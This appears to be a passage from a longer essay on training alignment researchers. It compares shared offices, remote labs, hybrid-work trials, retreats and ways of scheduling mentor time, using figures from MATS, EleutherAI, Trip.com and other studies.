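A measure of what fellows learn has to reflect their judgment more directly than whether they get a job or publish a paper. MATS already uses a test of research taste in selection. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 of 791 late-stage applicants took it, and mentors were about four times as likely to rank applicants who exceeded expectations on the test as those who fell below them. Fellows could take a new version at the start and end of the programme. But the test has so far predicted which applicants mentors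 prefer, so a higher score might mean only that a fellow had learned to think like a mentor.

Forecasts of experimental results, suggested earlier, would avoid that difficulty. To assess how well fellows choose problems, MATS could use the blind comparison of early and late proposals. Fellows should write the late proposal a year after the programme, without their mentor's help, and the judges should not know where each fellow worked.

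## Shared offices, distributed labs and ways to arrange contact

Until somebody runs such an experiment, labs and programmes have to rely mostly on evidence from other fields to decide where people should work. Many pay for offices in a few expensive cities and make exceptions for people who can't come.

### Where alignment researchers work

According to the essay *There should be more AI safety hubs*, most people in AI safety work in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford or Washington. Smaller groups work in cities such as Boston, Toronto and Singapore.

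In several of these cities, small organisations and independent researchers share an office. Constellation, the Berkeley centre behind the Astra fellowship, houses safety organisations. It also invites safety researchers from elsewhere to work there for three to six months and, according to its *Visiting Fellowship*, pays for their travel, housing and meals.

FAR Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023 and grew to about 30 members. It belongs to FAR.AI, a research non-profit that offers visitors up to four weeks free, according to its *Programs* page. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Its residents have included Apollo Research, ARENA and fellows on the MATS extension. LISA also hosts individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities.

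The large AI companies differ in how often they expect staff to come in. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* asks for three days a week in San Francisco and offers help with moving. Anthropic expects everyone to spend at least 25% of their time in one of its offices, and more in some roles. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, most staff live in the Bay Area and come in regularly, while some live further away and come for one week a month. London is the other main centre for this work, and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) advertised a post there in July.

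Attendance rules set how much time each person spends in the office, but a newcomer learns more if a mentor is there at the same time. Two people who each pick three of the five workdays at random are both in the office for 1.8 days a week on average (3 × 3/5). If they each come for one week a month, they overlap for about three weeks a year when they pick the weeks at random and twelve when they agree on the dates.

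Some groups have no main office. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. It is now a non-profit with 15 full- and part-time staff and still coordinates most of its work on that public server. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 active members a month. The group spans over 30 countries and has produced over 200 papers and several widely used models, so people can do substantial AI research together without sharing an office.

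It is less clear how well a beginner can learn this way. EleutherAI asks people who want to learn about AI research to mostly observe. They can watch researchers argue about a result, which few offices would let a stranger do, but they get no feedback on their own work.

EleutherAI's staff and volunteers noticed this gap and started an online mentoring programme in 2025, with no budget. They received more than 500 applications and accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 people were still active at the end, and the programme led to at least four workshop papers, including one about composing piano music. The programme shows that many beginners will finish a remote project, but it provides little evidence about judgment in alignment.

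Apart Research, which describes itself as remote-first, finds people through weekend hackathons and gives promising ones further training. Local groups sometimes provide a place to meet. AI Safety Colombia's *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* puts the cost of its site at about $3,430, or $104 for each of the roughly 33 people who attended. The organisers worked unpaid, and Apart covered the judging and prizes. That is a cheap way to introduce people to each other, though a weekend is too short for much mentoring.

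### The argument over hubs

Supporters of hubs mostly talk about the people one meets there. On Constellation's website, Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research says it has "the highest density of AI safety talent" in the world, and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI says that "every lunch sparks rich discussions." Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Program Coordinator* (2026), another job advertisement, argues that a permanent office builds trust in a way that a conference cannot, because conversations have time to develop. MATS encourages fellows to attend in person because much of the programme's value comes from daily contact with other fellows and the wider field. Some people also want to be near AI companies. Manifold Markets' *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025) proposed an office in San Francisco because that is "where the cutting edge of AI development actually happens."

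These are testimonials and sales pitches, and people who disliked a hub are unlikely to appear on its website. The claims about chance meetings and trust still fit the evidence from Harvard, MIT and Glasgow fairly well. But among the retailer's engineers, a ten-minute walk between teammates was enough to remove the extra feedback, so the case for quick feedback is a reason to put a team in one room, not in a particular city.

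A large hub does have the advantage of putting more potential collaborators in the same place than a small one can. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that there were roughly 600 technical researchers in 2025. If they all worked in one city, they would form 179,700 possible pairs of colleagues. If they were spread evenly over six cities, only 29,700 of those pairs, or 17%, would be in the same city. This matters most to someone who needs an unusual partner, such as a cryptographer who also works on AI control, and less to a beginner, who mainly needs a good mentor and a few peers.

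One argument against concentration is that it excludes people who can't move to a hub. According to *There should be more AI safety hubs*, many mid-career professionals can't move as easily as recent graduates, even if they're convinced the work matters. Others can't get a visa. Anthropic sponsors visas but says it can't do so successfully for every role and every candidate. A new office in Toronto might help someone who can't get an American visa, but one in Seattle wouldn't. AI Safety México ran its part of an Apart hackathon in both Mérida and Guadalajara to reach "communities that a single-city event would have excluded."

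The essay also warns that too much concentration can lead to "excessive groupthink and a lack of pursuit of novel ideas." It cites the different priorities of researchers in Britain and the Bay Area as a healthy source of debate. The London Initiative for Safe AI likewise aimed to encourage many different research agendas. Neighbouring labs at Jussieu came to cite more of the same work, which is some evidence for the worry. But a second city only helps if its researchers keep some independence. If researchers in both cities train in the same fellowships and apply to the same funders, they may end up with the same blind spots.

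Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a grant of $1.7 million over three years for FAR.Labs, which hoped to have 40 to 50 members. That is $11,000 to $14,000 per member per year, on top of what members pay. By comparison, the salary in OpenAI's advertisement starts at $250,000. Moving may cost the researcher more than the desk costs the funder, especially if a partner has to give up a job.

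The essay concedes that the people who could run a new hub well have other valuable things to do, and that a hub is hard to justify before a city has people to fill it. New hubs might also draw researchers away from places where they would have done better work. A commenter asked when a city should get a hub, and suggested that Boston was long overdue while Seattle should wait for more momentum. For training, the number of senior researchers is probably a better criterion than the total, because thirty newcomers with no experienced researcher would have nobody to learn judgment from.

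### Trials of hybrid work

People who live near an office still have to decide how often to go in. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports the largest experiment on this, which involved 1,612 engineers, marketers and finance staff at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. For six months from August 2021, those born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in all week.

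Bloom and colleagues found that the option to work from home cut the share of people who quit from 7.2% to 4.8%. They found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over the following two years, or in how many lines of code the engineers wrote. The result for reviews is fairly precise, since the 95% confidence interval in each of the four half-yearly rounds excludes a loss of more than about 0.15 of a grade on a five-grade scale. They also found no difference in the innovation and learning scores that reviewers gave some people.

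The trial tested less home working than the policy allowed. Volunteers used about 55% of their home days and the rest about 40%, an average of 0.9 days a week, so the trial mostly compared four days in the office with five. Trip.com gave everybody the hybrid schedule in February 2022, so the later reviews could reveal lasting harm from the first six months, but not the effects of two years of hybrid work compared with two years in the office.

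Randomising individuals also hides any harm that whole teams share. People in the control group came in on Wednesdays, but some of their teammates were at home. If one absent teammate reduces feedback for everyone, as it seemed to at the online retailer, both groups would have lost some feedback and the comparison would not show it.

The trial's biggest limitation for alignment training is that Trip.com excluded interns and new staff on probation, because it considered on-site learning and mentoring particularly important for them. Participants had been at the company for 6.4 years on average. An alignment lab can reasonably let experienced researchers work from home one day a week and expect to keep more of them, but the trial provides no evidence about newcomers in their first months.

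*Is Hybrid Work the Best of Both Worlds?* (Choudhury, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller trial that covered a wider range of office days. It randomly varied how often staff at an organisation in Bangladesh came in. In a summary for Harvard, Duarte identifies the organisation as the charity BRAC, where 148 people took part for nine weeks. Those who came in about two days a week felt less isolated and more satisfied than those who came in more often or less often.

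Their performance ratings were no different, but the trial was too small to detect modest effects. With three equal groups of about 49 people, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Nine weeks is also too short to see whether people who came in more often became better at their jobs. The finding about isolation is more useful because some MATS extension fellows complained of the same problem, and the finding suggests that two days a week may be enough to relieve it.

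### What people gain from a retreat

People who live too far away for weekly office days can meet their colleagues at a retreat. *Office at Offsite* (Ayoubi, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a software company with 281 employees in 17 countries and no offices. It compares how pairs of employees interacted on a company-wide chat channel before and after a company retreat in January 2020.

Pairs in which both people attended became more likely to interact than pairs in which at least one did not. Most of the gain went to people who were already similar. Ayoubi and colleagues found that each difference between two people in gender, ethnicity or country of residence reduced the gain by about 1.5 percentage points.

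Sharing a taxi seemed to reverse this pattern. The company grouped people into taxis at the airport if their flights landed within 10 to 20 minutes of each other, so chance largely determined who shared one. The researchers left out people who had also taken the same flight. The figures in the table follow from their estimates.

| Differences between the two people | Gain without a shared taxi | Gain with a shared taxi |
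|---|---|---|
| None | +4.0 points | +3.1 points |
| One | +2.5 points | +4.7 points |
| Two | +1.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Three | −0.5 points | +7.9 points |

The likely explanation is that people at a large event tend to talk to others like themselves, while in a taxi they talk to whoever is there. The extra gain from sharing a taxi appeared for pairs of different gender or ethnic origin, but not for pairs who lived in different countries.

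The taxi result is better evidence than the overall effect of the retreat. The number of pairs in the data implies that 254 of the 281 employees attended, so the overall comparison depends on the 27 who did not, who may have been less sociable or about to leave. The outcome is also modest, because two people can chat on a channel meant partly for socialising without teaching each other anything.

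Lawyers' billing records provide a more demanding test, because they show who worked together for clients. In *Rewiring the organizational network*, Kneeland and Kleinbaum (2025) studied annual retreats at a large American law firm, following more than 700 partners over eight years. They report in Babson Thought & Action's *Resolve to Network* that in the two months after a retreat, attendees received 24% more new requests to collaborate than non-attendees. Both groups started asking more new colleagues to work with them, but only attendees received more requests.

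Almost 17% of the new working relationships continued over the next two years. Partners chose whether to attend, and those looking for new work had more reason to go, so the 24% is probably too high an estimate of the retreat's effect. Still, the pattern is relevant to remote junior researchers. They could message more people without attending a retreat, but people who have met them are more likely to think of them when a project comes up.

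### Choices for a programme or lab

It makes sense for people who will work apart to meet first, because finding the right person and learning to trust them seems harder at a distance than continuing to work together. Meeting first has the best support of the options here, since it fits the Jussieu relocations, the randomised meetings at Harvard and the emails from Moscow that the Glasgow group believed. This evidence concerns whether people work together or trust each other, and only the Glasgow case also covers what they learned.

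In MARS, a part-time mentoring programme run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, small teams first spend a week together, then work remotely for about ten weeks. During the remote period they work about 8 hours a week and meet their mentors weekly. If people work 40 hours in the shared week, that week makes up about a third of their time on the project. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the organisers pay for flights, lodging and visas, which removes some of the obstacles that keep people away from longer programmes.

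A lab also has to decide whether to mix in-person and remote staff. One remote teammate can move everybody's conversations onto video. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, a study of Microsoft by Yang and colleagues, found that a person's own remote work and their colleagues' remote work each contributed to many of the changes in how people communicated. Someone who comes to an office while their collaborators stay at home therefore gets only part of the benefit.

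There is fairly good evidence that keeping a whole team in one place helps everyday feedback. Making everyone remote may be fairer, but it did not restore that feedback at the retailer. A hybrid team should at least agree on which days to come in. Trip.com fixed its home days, so everyone was in the office on the other three.

When a lab has few desks, it should give them first to junior researchers and the senior people who teach them, since the retailer's young and recently hired engineers gained most from sitting with their team. That finding is good evidence about comments on code but only indirect evidence about research judgment. The senior researchers will finish less of their own work, and a junior who learns from only one mentor may also pick up that mentor's preferences. Moving juniors to a different mentor every six months would help prevent this, though they would have to build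 a new relationship each time.

Short visits can help people who can't move. A visitor sees habits that nobody would think to mention on a call, as the Glasgow physicists did. The best evidence is that one case and the studies of retreats, so it is much stronger on what a visit can do than on how often visits work. The four free weeks that FAR.Labs offers are long enough to work on a real problem with someone. Joint papers took years to appear at Jussieu, though, so a host shouldn't judge a visit by them.

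The taxi result suggests that hosts should choose some of the people a visitor meets in advance. Instead of relying on a welcome party, they could put the visitor in a small group with two people from other teams for lunch or an afternoon of debugging. This costs almost nothing, and a lab with many visitors could choose the groups at random and check later who stayed in touch.

None of these arrangements will work if teaching leaves senior researchers worse off. Emanuel and colleagues provide good evidence of what they give up by teaching, but none of these studies tested whether rewarding mentors produces more or better mentoring. Trip.com's reviews of team leaders can include a score for developing the people who report to them, which is one way to reward mentoring. A lab that rewarded the number of comments would get many short ones. It could instead ask former trainees a year later whose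 advice had changed what they did.

Distributed teams can also write more down, and people seem to do some of this anyway. In data from the hybrid trial in Bangladesh, Choudhury, Espinosa and colleagues (2026) found that emails were 12% longer when the sender and recipient were not in the same place. Emails from managers to people on their own team were 61% longer. Some of the extra text probably explained what the manager would otherwise have said aloud, but some may have been used to check up on people. Choudhury, Espinosa and colleagues' *Internal Communication and Remote Work* lists coordination and monitoring among the things that sharing an office can affect.

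A research log should include the runs that failed and the reason for each change of plan. Recordings of working sessions can show a beginner how an expert looks at a graph. No study has tested whether either improves judgment in alignment. A recorded expert also can't see what the viewer is doing wrong, so the junior could make recordings too. If the junior records an hour of their own debugging and the mentor watches twenty minutes of it at double speed, the mentor may spot a mistake that the junior wouldn't have known to mention. This takes ten minutes of the mentor's time, and the two don't need to be awake at the same hour.

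Finally, a remote mentor can involve the junior researcher in choosing the problem. Lin and colleagues found that distant coauthors of unequal standing were less likely to conceive research together, and online programmes can easily reproduce this pattern. In EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, the 2026 project descriptions usually list the tasks, preparation and expected results before anyone has joined, which is sensible for beginners who have five weeks. One project, on matching astronomical data between surveys, also asks participants to lead its direction and make research choices with a mentor's guidance.

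A mentor who has already chosen a project could share the two or three ideas they rejected and ask the junior to rank them all before hearing the reasons. Going by Brucks and Levav's experiment, this should work about as well on a video call as in person. Whether it makes juniors better at choosing problems is unknown, but it takes only about an hour per project. Mentors may also learn something if they find they can't explain why they rejected an idea.

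### The same mentor hours, arranged differently

A mentor with limited time has to decide when to spend it. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists the winter 2027 programme as 12 weeks of 40 hours each. In winter 2023–24, mentors typically had about three fellows and gave each about two hours a week. At that rate, each fellow would get 24 hours of the mentor's time over 12 weeks, and the mentor would spend 72 hours in total.

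Suppose the mentor instead spends 39 hours with the three fellows in the same office in the first week, then one hour a week with each by video for the remaining 11 weeks. The total is still 72 hours (39 + 11 × 3). In the first week, the mentor can spend 13 hours with each fellow individually or work with all three at once.

| Arrangement | First week, per fellow | Each later week, per fellow | Total per fellow | Mentor's total |
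|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly meetings | 2 hours | 2 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Shared week, fellows in turn | 13 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Shared week, fellows together | 39 hours | 1 hour | 50 hours | 72 hours |

The mentor can double each fellow's contact, without spending more time, by working with the fellows together. The 39 hours are a little under half of the 90 that Checkhov spent with the Glasgow group in a week.

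For some purposes, time with a mentor in a group is less useful than time alone with them. Group time works well for unrecognised knowledge, because three people can watch as easily as one while a mentor reads raw answers before looking at a score. Long sessions side by side also help with mismatched salience, since the mentor can see each fellow's screen and notice a setting that nobody asked about. The shared week offers less advantage for ostensive knowledge, such as what a suspicious training curve looks like, because a screen share works nearly as well.

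Whether a mentor shares concealed knowledge depends more on trust than on hours of contact. A mentor who has spent a week with someone may be more willing to admit that a published method failed on the first thirty attempts. The mentor can then send the details in a message.

Weekly meetings are better for learning to interpret results and choose what to do next. In the first week the fellows have no results of their own, so the mentor can only show them how other projects went. In later weeks they can bring their experiments and practise predicting the results and the mentor's advice. Cutting those meetings from two hours to one leaves less time for this practice. A fellow who already works carefully but chooses problems badly may lose more from the shorter meetings than they gain from the shared week.

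Uncognizable knowledge, such as fluency in how the field thinks, probably takes months of contact to acquire. Even 50 hours with a mentor is only about a tenth of a fellow's working time, so most of that contact would have to be with other people. A fellow in a shared office hears other researchers discuss their work every day, whether or not their mentor is there. A remote fellow could get some of the same exposure from a group like EleutherAI, if the group lets them take part as well as watch.

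The mentor also has to set aside the time. Thirty-nine hours is a full working week for someone who probably has another job, whereas two hours for each of three fellows fits around that job. MARS pays part of mentors' travel costs for its shared week, but this doesn't free up their time. A lab could do that by counting teaching as part of a mentor's work.

The first week may not be the best time to meet in person. When Checkhov made his second visit to Glasgow, the group had plenty of specific questions because they had spent most of a year failing to measure a high Q. Three days together at the start and two more in week five would let fellows get to know the mentor early and later discuss mistakes they had made themselves, though anyone who lives abroad would need a second flight. If there is money for only one trip and the first few video calls have gone well, week five is probably the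 better choice.
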